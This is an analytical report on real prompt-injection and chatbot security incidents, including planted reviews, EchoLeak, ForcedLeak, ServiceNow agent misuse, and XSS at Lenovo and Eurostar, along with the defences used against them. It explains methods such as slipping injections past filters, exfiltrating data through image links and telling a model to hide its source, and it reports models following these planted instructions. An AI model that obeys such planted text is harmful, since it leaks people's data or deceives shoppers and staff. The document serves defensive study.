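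Tools are spreading quickly on these sites. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April, Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 used tools written by the sites' own developers. Descriptions leaked from the plugin suggest that these custom tools include order lookups, database access and password recovery. The researchers didn't test them because doing so might have changed real records, so the study doesn't show how many check authorisation.

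### A planted review reaches a shopper

To exploit the second flaw, an attacker needs only a form where the public can post text, not a forged request. Many plugins have a crawler, a program that regularly copies the visible text of the site's pages so that the chatbot can answer questions about them. In the researchers' tests, the crawlers of 15 plugins copied customers' reviews along with the rest of the text.

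Kaya and colleagues tested whether chatbots in real shops read customer reviews, where an attacker could plant instructions. They randomly chose 100 shops that used the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments in 41 of them, and 36 displayed these on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots in those 36 shops why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the review. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The test did not show whether an attack would succeed, as the 13 shops might have used models that ignore planted instructions.

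This example is based on the attack in the simulation. A shop sells a one-litre bottle, and an employee of a rival brand posts a review of it. The review begins with the bottle's full name and some praise, followed by an instruction for any chatbot reading it to search the web for the rival brand and give the results, with links, before answering.

That night the crawler copies the page and cuts it into overlapping pieces of about 600 tokens. One piece holds the end of the owner's description and the review, with no sign that two people wrote it. On Thursday Anna asks the chatbot about the bottle. Retrieval selects pieces that resemble her question, and the rival's employee repeated the product's name so that this one would match. The plugin adds the piece to the end of the system prompt. The piece contains an instruction to search for the rival brand, so the model makes that tool call and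 shows Anna the rival's links in the shop's own chat window.

Anna has no reason to suspect the review, which she may never have seen. The owner's records show only an ordinary question and an odd answer, because 13 of the 15 plugins don't record the retrieved text. The chatbot is likely to retrieve the same piece of the review for every later shopper who asks about the bottle, until someone deletes the review and the crawler runs again.

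How often the attack works depends heavily on which role the plugin assigns to retrieved text. Seven plugins put it in the system role, four in the assistant role and three in the user role. Only one used the tool role, which is meant for this purpose, through OpenAI's own document search. The seven plugins that used the system role were on about 12,900 sites in April 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total. The researchers couldn't see the role labels in most of the commercial plugins, so they asked the chatbot which role a passage had come in and took the majority of five answers. This method had given the right result where they could check it.

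Kaya and colleagues suspect that the programmers chose the system role to make sure the model used the text. This is understandable, because a chatbot that ignores the shop's product pages is useless. But the system role also makes the model more likely to obey a command in the text, and the programmers may not have realised that anyone except the owner could add to it.

In the simulation with the second system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction in nine of ten runs when the text was at the end of the system prompt, and in none of ten when the same text was in the tool role. If Anna's shop used this model and 200 people asked about the bottle in a month, the chatbot would send about 180 of them an advertisement for the rival at the first rate. With only ten runs, the true rate for the tool role could still be as high as about one in four. Averaged over all 11 models,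 the rates were about 35% for the system prompt and 6% for the tool role.

More capable models are not necessarily safer. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 never followed the instruction in either position, while several newer or larger models followed it nearly every time when it was in the system prompt. The researchers think this is because stronger models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains.

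The same method could do Anna more harm than an advertisement for a rival. It could show her a false customer service number or a link to a fake payment page, and she would have more reason to trust either one in the shop's own chat window than in a stranger's email.

### What the researchers proposed and what the suppliers changed

A server can fully prevent forged conversation histories in two ways, both of which use ordinary code to check messages. It can keep its own copy of the conversation and accept only the newest message from the browser, or it can sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any message whose signature is missing or wrong.

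Kaya and colleagues reported the forgery flaw to the suppliers in October 2024. By December, the supplier of the most popular plugin had moved the chat history to its server and written stricter template prompts. The supplier of the second most popular plugin only added a log warning for detected forgeries, explaining that some customers' set-ups depend on being able to modify messages. The other six plugins still had the flaw when the study appeared. Those six and the second most popular plugin were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

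Reviews are harder to deal with because a shop may want its chatbot to tell shoppers what other customers thought. The simplest improvement is to put all retrieved text in the tool role, which lowered the attacks' success rate but not to zero. Marking the start and end of the text with tags helped somewhat, mainly with OpenAI's models. The researchers also wrote UGCBuster, a program that uses a language model to find the parts of a page that hold text from the public, so that the owner can leave them out. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts and wrongly flagged one other. It cost about five cents a page, so one pass over a shop with 500 pages would cost about $25.

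To protect tools, the researchers had a language model rewrite each tool's instructions to include rules against misuse, such as never using a channel other than the configured one. This reduced attack success by 40 to 75%. An attack that had always worked would still succeed in 25 to 60% of attempts, so these rules can't replace a restriction in ordinary code. The study's conference reviewers also noted that neither new defence had been tested against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. For example, someone who learned how UGCBuster recognises comments could try to write a shop review that looks like a product description.

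The suppliers of the two most popular plugins also received a report about planted reviews, but neither had acted on it by publication.

### Replies that carry code

Besides steering what the chatbot writes or which tools it calls, an attacker can exploit a chat window that treats the chatbot's replies as part of the web page's code.

A web page mixes text for people with code that the browser runs with the website's privileges. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets their own code into a page that someone else opens. The code can change what that person sees, record what they type or, in many cases, copy their session cookie, which often lets the attacker use the victim's account without a password. Comment boxes used to be a common route for such code, and websites learned to convert visitors' text so that the browser displays any code in it without running it. A programmer who does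 this for comments may forget to do it for a chatbot's replies because they seem to come from the company, even though a visitor can tell the chatbot what to write.

Researchers at the news site Cybernews exploited Lena, a customer assistant that Lenovo had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces their report. The researchers' message, about 400 characters long, asked an ordinary question about a laptop, then requested the answer in HTML with an image from a nonexistent address. When the browser failed to load the image, code attached to it sent the session cookies to the researchers' server.

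At this point the attacker had stolen only his own cookie. But Lenovo's system stored the reply in the conversation history, and a customer could ask to speak to a support agent. When the agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser also tried to load the picture and sent out the agent's cookie. With that cookie, an attacker could enter the support system as the agent, read other customers' live chats and perhaps see older ones too.

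Lenovo confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it without putting customers at risk. *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) reported that nothing suggested criminals had used the flaw. Cybernews also warned that an attacker might be able to run system commands and install hidden access to Lenovo's network, but said it had not tried either. That warning is speculative, because a script in an agent's browser normally needs a second flaw to run commands on the company's servers.

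Cybernews recommends removing any code from a chatbot's replies before a browser displays them. It also recommends a content security policy, which lists the sources from which the browser may load scripts and pictures. Neither measure requires the model to recognise the attack. A company could go further by showing replies as plain text and using ordinary code to add links only to pages on its own site.

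### Why less was at stake at Eurostar

The train operator Eurostar had a similar flaw in its website chatbot. The security firm Pen Test Partners published the details in December 2025 (Willing, 2025, *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*). The system prompt told the model to write its answers in HTML so they could link to help pages, and the chat window ran whatever HTML came back. Ross Donald, who did the test, first had to get past a filter that blocked unsuitable messages.

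Donald got past the filter by forging the chat history. Eurostar's server signed messages that had passed the filter, much as Kaya and colleagues recommend. This protects a conversation only if the server checks the signature on every message, and Eurostar's checked only the newest. Donald sent a harmless new message and rewrote an older one. The model then revealed its name and system prompt, and produced HTML of his choice.

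In the test, the code ran only in Donald's own browser. This is called self-XSS, and an attacker gains nothing from it alone. The code might also have reached other people, because the server accepted made-up conversation IDs. If the server replayed a stored conversation to anyone who supplied the same ID, one visitor's code could appear in another visitor's chat. Pen Test Partners didn't test this.

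Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all data. This greatly limited the harm. Donald had full control over the model's instructions, but the model couldn't look up bookings or change accounts, so his prompt injection couldn't expose customer data. If Eurostar had connected the chatbot to its booking system, the same forged history might have exposed passengers' details, unless the booking system had its own authorisation check.

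The answer is less convincing for code in the replies, because that danger depends on what the visitor's browser can reach. A script running in the browser of a customer logged in to the same website may be able to act with that customer's login, whatever the chatbot is connected to. Customers were safer from this mainly because an attacker first needed a way to get the code into their chat, and nobody had shown one.

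A developer of Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models against attacks, argues in *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. In his view, a vulnerability requires crossing a security boundary and causing demonstrated harm. Some companies publish their system prompts, so revealing one does little harm, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers to report flaws, doesn't normally accept self-XSS. He agrees that the HTML flaw needed fixing, but says it would have been serious only if the code had run in another user's or a support agent's session.

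This is a fair account of what Pen Test Partners proved, and by the same standard Lenovo's flaw was serious, since support agents did open the stored conversations. The argument is weaker as advice to a company. Whether an attack could reach other Eurostar visitors was untested, so the company could not assume they were safe. An attack could also have become possible without any change to the chatbot if Eurostar had later let staff read the conversations. Removing code from replies takes little work compared with checking, after each such change, who can now see them.

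Eurostar was also slow to act on the warning. Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and got no answer for nearly a month. According to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, Eurostar lost the reports when it moved to a new reporting page. When a partner in the firm asked Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn to confirm receipt, the head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail. Eurostar told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing. Willing reports that the security firm confirmed the fixes before publication, but also quotes Donald as doubting whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

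On 2 September 2026, Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the chatbot module of Drupal, which is free software for building websites. As in the review attack, an attacker could plant instructions in a site's own content. These could make the chatbot produce a script, which the module failed to remove from certain kinds of answer. As in the Lenovo attack, the script could then run when someone asked the chatbot a question. Drupal rated the flaw "moderately critical", or 10 out of 25, because the attack was complex, required broad permissions on the site and worked only with an uncommon configuration. The flaw affected module versions before 1.3.13 and versions 1.4.0 to 1.4.7, and Drupal knew of no public exploit code.

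## Emails, forms and tickets that make an assistant leak company data

Eurostar's chatbot couldn't look up a booking, so a stranger who took control of it had little to steal. The assistants that companies give their staff can leak more, because they search mailboxes, customer records and support tickets for employees. Outsiders can't open these assistants, but they can send an email, fill in a web form or file a ticket, then wait for an employee to ask a question that makes the assistant read it. In 2025, security researchers used these routes to get data out of Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow products.

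### How a link or a picture carries data out

The assistant's reply goes to the employee, so an attacker who has planted an instruction still needs a way to receive the result. An ordinary web address can provide one, because it can contain extra text, such as a search term, as well as the location of a page. The browser sends the whole address to the server, which usually records it in a log.

Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant look up the price a company plans to bid for a contract. The assistant ends its answer with a link to the attacker's website and puts the price, 4200000, at the end of the address. If an employee clicks the link, the attacker can read the bid in the website's server log.

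A picture works without a click because the browser normally requests it as soon as the reply appears. The picture can be a single transparent dot that nobody notices.

One defence removes links to outside sites before the employee sees the reply. Another, a content security policy, allows pictures only from approved sites. Microsoft used both and Salesforce used the second, but the researchers found gaps in each.

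### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found a series of flaws in Copilot and named them EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team combined the flaws into an attack that began with one email from any sender.

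The email first had to pass a filter that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the email got through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. A short message resembles few of the questions an employee might ask, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections. Each section had a heading on a common office topic, such as leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics.

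The instructions made the model pick the most sensitive information it had received and put it in a web address. The information could come from the conversation so far or from any file or message that Copilot had retrieved for the model.

Copilot removed outside links only if they were in the usual notation, so the researchers used another, which puts the address on a separate line like a footnote. It worked for pictures as well as links. The content security policy still stopped the browser from contacting their server directly, so they searched the permitted Microsoft domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint that required the employee to accept an invitation first, and one in Teams that did not. The browser requested the picture from Teams, which passed the request to the researchers' server with the secret in the address.

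The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so the employee would see no sign of it among the answer's sources.

"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email. But she had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, so the attacker could not choose when the attack ran or exactly what it took. Ravia gives no figure for how often Copilot retrieved the email.

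*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls the attack the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), in a short post, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim is narrower and easier to defend. He writes that in earlier attacks, the victim had to point the chatbot to a malicious page, or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

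Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (Information Security Buzz; The Hacker News, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*). Ravia doesn't say which of the gaps Microsoft closed.

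### A web form in Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales prospects. Its Agentforce platform lets companies build assistants that work with those records. Many companies also put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their websites, and each submission creates a new record, known as a lead. The security firm Noma found it could plant instructions in this form and named the flaw ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum post that reproduces Noma's full report.

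Most of the form's fields accept 40 or 80 characters, but the description field accepts 42,000, so Noma put its instructions there. The instructions took only about 400 characters, so a much shorter limit would not have stopped them. Noma wrote them as a list of questions from a prospective customer. The list included some harmless questions, a request for the email addresses of the company's leads and, at the end, a request for a picture with those email addresses in its URL. When an employee asked the assistant to deal with the lead, it looked up the email addresses and produced the picture.

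Noma also wrote the employee's request, which told the assistant to answer the lead's questions and draft a reply. A salesperson could realistically ask for this, but it gave the model the employee's permission to act on the form's contents. A request for a plain summary would have been a harder test of the attack.

The browser could load the picture because Salesforce's content security policy listed a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5, and browsers then accepted pictures from Noma's server as if they came from Salesforce. The policy, which the report prints, also allowed every address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent space. The lapsed domain therefore may not have been the only way to send data out, though Noma doesn't discuss this.

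Microsoft's and Salesforce's policies both failed because they treated a domain name as proof that a destination was safe. A domain can host a service that forwards requests elsewhere, and it can change owners.

Noma reported the flaw, which scored 9.4 for severity, on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain, according to SecurityWeek. From 8 September it also enforced a list of trusted addresses for the links its assistants generate or call, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce said the list would protect data "after a successful prompt injection", so it did not claim to have stopped the injection itself.

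The list also depends on each customer's administrators, who have to add every outside domain their assistants need and may add too much if they are in a hurry. PromptArmor, a security vendor, warns against entries broad enough to cover sites where anyone can post content.

### A support ticket in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software handles support tickets and other requests inside companies. Its Now Assist product uses agents, which are assistants with one narrow job each. An agent that can't finish a task alone can call on others. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested whether an outsider could exploit this cooperation.

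As AppOmni's report explains, Costello set up one agent to categorise tickets and another that could read, create and change records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary. When an administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it used the second to copy the text. The user could then read the confidential text in his own ticket.

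ServiceNow's access rules never let the low-level user open the confidential ticket. But agents normally act with the permissions of whoever starts them. In this case that was an administrator, so the agents became "confused deputies", using the administrator's access on the low-level user's behalf. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

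In the ticket test, the data never left ServiceNow. A filter on links and pictures would not have stopped the leak, because the attacker had legitimate access to the place where the agents put the text.

### Whose fault are the defaults?

ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* (February 2026) reports that the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello described the problem to The Hacker News as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He thinks companies should have to switch the feature on themselves.

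ServiceNow's position is understandable, because cooperation between specialised agents is much of what its customers pay for. Customers can also limit the danger by requiring an employee to approve sensitive actions, or by separating agents into teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that edits records.

However, customers can only use these settings if they know they need to. Costello lists three defaults that let agents find one another: the standard models support it, agents on the same channel join the same team, and newly published agents are visible to their teammates. He says customers often don't realise their agents have been grouped. Those customers are unlikely to have weighed the risk, which is a good reason to make the feature opt-in, at least for agents that can change records.

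Besides the three defaults, the attack needed tools that run without an employee's approval. Costello's report treats approval as a separate choice for each tool. A company could therefore leave agent cooperation on and still require approval for changes and emails, though Costello acknowledged to AdExchanger that requiring it would undercut the automation.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject because it launched a product in November 2025 that protects Now Assist agents from such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). This is a reason for caution about how alarming it claims the problem is, but not about whether the attack worked, since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

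### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025) proposed a test for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An assistant is vulnerable if it can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison applied the test to EchoLeak and, in *ForcedLeak*, to the Salesforce flaw. The table also covers ServiceNow and the repairs.

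| Case | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | Condition removed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The employee's emails, files and chats | An email from any sender | A picture request that Teams forwarded | Probably the way out, though Ravia doesn't describe the repair |
| ForcedLeak | Sales leads | A public web form | A picture on a lapsed but trusted domain | The way out |
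| ServiceNow | Records the administrator could read | A ticket's description | The attacker's own ticket, or email | None by default; customers can restrict the agents |

Willison lists more than a dozen products with similar flaws since 2023 and says that suppliers usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is normally the easiest condition to remove. Companies buy assistants to work with private data and often need them to read customers' emails and forms, but few employees need them to display pictures from unknown websites.

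The model may still follow planted instructions after this repair, so the data is at risk again if someone finds another way to extract it. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an April entry in an incident monitor, describes prompt injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. According to the entry, data leaked despite patches and safety mechanisms.

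Companies can also filter the incoming text, but Willison distrusts this defense. Vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. The EchoLeak researchers, for example, got past Microsoft's filter by wording the instructions as if they were meant for a person.

Ravia wants filters to look for something more specific than suspicious wording. He thinks the warning sign in EchoLeak was that an outside email made the model use internal company data. He calls this a "scope violation", and Aim Labs has developed a product to detect it. The idea addresses the real problem, but a simple ban would block useful work, because a genuine customer's email asking when her order will arrive also makes the assistant look up internal data. The filter would have to judge whether she is entitled to the answer, and Ravia doesn't explain how.

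For this test, "a way to send data out" should include any place that an outsider or a low-level user can read. A reviewer who looked only for internet connections could approve the ServiceNow set-up, even though the attacker needed just a shared record.

### Harm that the three conditions miss

Willison designed his test for stolen data, so it doesn't cover wrongful changes to records. Costello's agents didn't have to reveal any private data or send anything out to give a user the administrator role. An assistant that reads customers' emails and can cancel orders could pass the test and still cancel the wrong ones. A company also has to ask what untrusted text could make the assistant change.

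Salesforce tightened its controls on such changes shortly before ForcedLeak became public. According to its *Security Advisories*, on 14 August 2025 it began to require a person's confirmation before an assistant updated customers' contact details. On 25 August it announced the same requirement for order cancellations, password resets and several other actions. Salesforce changed its standard actions for all customers, whereas ServiceNow left the choice to each customer. Companies with their own custom Salesforce actions still have to add the confirmation themselves.

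Asking for confirmation helps only if the person asked is not the attacker. It could have stopped Costello's attack, because the agents would have asked the administrator, but it would not have protected the Instagram accounts, because the thief was chatting with Meta's assistant and would have said yes. An employee who gets dozens of these requests a day may also approve them without reading them.

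The test also misses planted reviews that send shoppers to a rival, as these involve no private data. Some leaks don't involve an attacker. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured what the websites of chatbot platforms send to third-party trackers, outside services that record visitors' activity. Some sites passed on conversation titles and users' exact prompts. A substantial number also passed on the email address the user had registered with, so a tracker could connect a sensitive question to a named person.

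Many of these leaks were accidents. Trackers routinely collect the title of each page, and a chatbot's page title often contains a summary of the conversation. An employee who asks such a chatbot about a planned redundancy could therefore reveal it to an outside company, even if no one has planted any text.

### How often planted instructions work

None of the three demonstrations included an attack success rate. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) measured the success rate of a related attack, in which someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page written by an attacker. The page looks harmless because the attacker has hidden some text from human readers, but ChatGPT can still read it.

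The researchers compared two methods of making the model follow the hidden text. In the older method, the page contains a false signal that the summary is finished, so the model moves on to the attacker's task. This worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). In the new method, the hidden text presents the user's request and the start of the page as an example, which the model imitates by carrying out the attacker's task. This worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%).

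A supplier that tested only the older technique could have concluded that its chatbot was fairly safe. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap when they disguised planted commands as text from a more trusted source.

The 72% covers only the first step, so it does not measure the chance that private data leaks. In a separate demonstration, Yang and colleagues stored a made-up birthday in ChatGPT's memory and tried to extract it. The server log lists three requests within five seconds. ChatGPT opened the attacker's page, then a second page with text meant to overcome its refusal to send personal data, and finally an address that contained the birthday.

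The researchers give no success rate for the whole chain. If, for example, it had three independent steps that each worked 72% of the time, it would succeed in 0.72³, or about 37%, of attempts. The true rate could be much lower, since models often refuse to send out personal data. The demonstration also used ChatGPT 5.2, while the 72% comes from version 5.3. All the prompts were in Korean, and the attacker had to guess roughly how the user would word the request.

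The data left through the chatbot's own browsing tool, unlike in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. The requests came from the chatbot supplier's servers, not the user's browser, so a content security policy would not have blocked them. A company whose assistant can browse the web therefore also has to control which addresses the tool may open.

### Has anyone used these attacks for crime?

No criminal use of EchoLeak, ForcedLeak or the ServiceNow technique has been documented. All three were demonstrations on real products, the middle grade of evidence. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, Noma described only what an attacker could do with ForcedLeak, and Costello attacked agents he had set up himself. The criminals who took data from Salesforce customers in August 2025 used stolen access tokens rather than ForcedLeak.

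The OECD entry says that the 2026 flaws were "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)", which could refer to criminal attacks or to researchers extracting test data from a working product.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. After an attack like EchoLeak, the employee would see an ordinary-looking answer and have no reason to complain. Microsoft runs the service that forwarded the data and could search its records for such requests, which makes its statement somewhat more credible. Its customers can't repeat that search. Salesforce customers can look for signs of an attack themselves, because a planted form stays in their database until someone deletes it. Noma advised them to search their leads for unusual instructions.

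## Data lost through chatbot suppliers and ordinary software flaws

In August 2025, criminals copied records from Salesforce customers. They had broken into the company behind a website chatbot called Drift and stolen the keys that connected it to its customers' records, so they did not have to deceive a model. In two other cases, at McDonald's and the consulting firm McKinsey, security researchers found they could reach millions of stored conversations through types of software flaws that are much older than chatbots.

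### Salesloft Drift and the stolen access tokens

Drift chats with visitors to a company's website and tracks the company's dealings with them. The Record reports that companies using Drift typically connect it to Salesforce, and that the sales-software firm Salesloft bought Drift in 2024.

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in to Salesforce once and approves Drift. Salesforce then issues an access token, a digital key that lets Drift act there on the customer's behalf. Drift attaches the token to each request, and Salesforce carries out the request if the token's permissions cover it. Using the token doesn't require a password or login code, so two-factor authentication can't stop a thief who has copied it. Access tokens usually expire, but a supplier often also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens until someone cancels the approval. Drift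 stored tokens for many companies, so one break-in opened the records of all of them.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, and published Mandiant's findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. The intruders used Salesloft's account on GitHub, where its programmers keep their code, to download code and look for stored passwords and keys. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account. In a later summary, Salesloft added that they had used personal access tokens, which stand in for a programmer's password on GitHub, but it did not explain how they obtained these.

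*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August, more than four months after the break-in began. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft first thought that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. By 28 August, Google had found that the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of accounts, and it told customers to treat every key stored in Drift as compromised.

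The usual figure for the number of victims comes from Google's threat researchers, who told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 "potentially impacted organizations". In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Many victims probably saw no reason to announce a theft, and some companies on Google's list may have lost nothing, so the true number could be well below 700 and still far above 22. Google's list may also be incomplete. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

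Criminals carried out this attack. The FBI's 2025 alert, *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances*, covers these thieves and another group that broke into Salesforce accounts to steal data and extort victims.

### What the thieves looked for

Cloudflare (2025), which runs a network that protects websites, described its losses in detail. It used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it, but the token let the thieves read its customer support cases. They logged in on 12 August and spent the next two days counting records and checking Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

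The thieves mainly wanted more credentials, and Larsen and colleagues found that they searched the stolen text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases are likely to contain credentials because customers paste in technical logs and settings when they ask for help. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but it searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program control a customer's Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. If it hadn't replaced them, a break-in at Drift's owner could have spread to Cloudflare's customers, who may never have used Drift.

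Cloudflare recommends giving each outside service the least access it needs and accepting its token only from known internet addresses. The second measure would probably have stopped this theft. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of addresses, while the thieves used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. But they had been inside Drift's own systems and might have found a way to send requests from there, so limiting access still matters. For example, a token that can only add new sales leads can't export old support cases.

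An alert about the export would have come too late, since nobody responds within three minutes. But the thieves had first logged in from an unfamiliar address four and a half days earlier, and an alert then would have left plenty of time to cancel the token.

### McHire and the missing record-level check

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees hire through McHire, a website where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot supplied by Paradox.ai. Olivia collects applicants' contact details and shift availability and gives them a personality test. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, examined the site in June 2025. According to their account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed to choose from prepared answers. A buyer who had tested only the chatbot would have concluded that the system was safe.

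The researchers then went to the login page for restaurants, which had a small link for Paradox's staff. They entered 123456 as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant.

The test restaurant had no real applicants, so they applied for one of its jobs themselves. When they opened the application, their browser requested it from the server by number, roughly 64,185,742. They lowered the number and received a real applicant's details. The server had checked that they were logged in, but not that their restaurant was allowed to see that record. Programmers call this fault an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The missing record-level check is the same kind of authorisation check that keeps Anna from reading Ben's order, and is similar to the email check that failed at Meta.

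The missing record-level check was a more serious fault than the weak password, although the password attracted most of the ridicule. A better password would have kept strangers out, but anyone with an ordinary McHire login could still have read the records of other restaurants' applicants. The check would have limited the researchers to the test restaurant's records. Long random record numbers would have made guessing harder, but they can leak through shared links and logs, so the check would still have been needed.

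### How many applicants?

Carroll and Curry wrote that they could retrieve the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Judging by the record numbers, that is a rough count of records rather than people, since someone who applied to three restaurants could have three records. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information, but it gives no figure for the rest. "Most" could mean just over half, so up to 32 million records could contain personal details.

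Far fewer records were actually viewed. Paradox said the researchers downloaded seven, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The company was confident from its records that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. This does not rule out someone exploiting the missing check from another McHire account, but there is no evidence that anyone did, so the case is a demonstration of the flaw on a live system.

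Paradox also stressed that the researchers had accessed chats and "NOT job applications", but this distinction means little to someone who applied by chatting. According to the researchers, a record included the shifts an applicant could work, every change in the application's status and a token for logging in as that applicant.

Paradox called the test account a leftover that it should have closed. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that in June 2025, malware on a Paradox developer's own device stole hundreds of passwords, most of them weak and reused. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger login system since 2020. The stolen data also included a login for that system, with a cookie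 marked as valid until December 2025. These findings make the McHire password look less like a single oversight, but they don't show that anyone used the stolen passwords to take applicants' data.

### McKinsey's assistant, Lilli

McKinsey's staff use an internal assistant called Lilli to search the firm's research and prepare client work. In March 2026, CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claimed that an AI agent had gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Price told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in language-model fees.

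The agent found a public description of more than 200 addresses through which programs could use Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these, which stored users' searches in the database, was open to SQL injection. A program sends a search as a pair, such as the field name "topic" with the value "steel prices". McKinsey's programmers used the standard defence, parameterised queries, to send the values to the database separately from the SQL command, but they put the field names straight into the command. Parameterised queries can't protect field names, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column. The code has to compare each name with a fixed list and reject any that aren't on it.

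CodeWall said the database contained 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and the names of 728,000 files. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "never at risk".

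These statements can both be true, because CodeWall listed what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey reported only whether its investigators had found that anyone opened client information. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian makes this distinction in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026). He finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the totals, which might be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. Some later coverage omitted the distinction. For example, Digital Health Insights wrote in *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) that the agent "accessed" more than 46.5 million messages.

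Price told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had read and amended the post before publication. If so, the firm had a chance to object to the numbers, which supports CodeWall's account. The case counts as a demonstration on a live system, but its full extent is unconfirmed.

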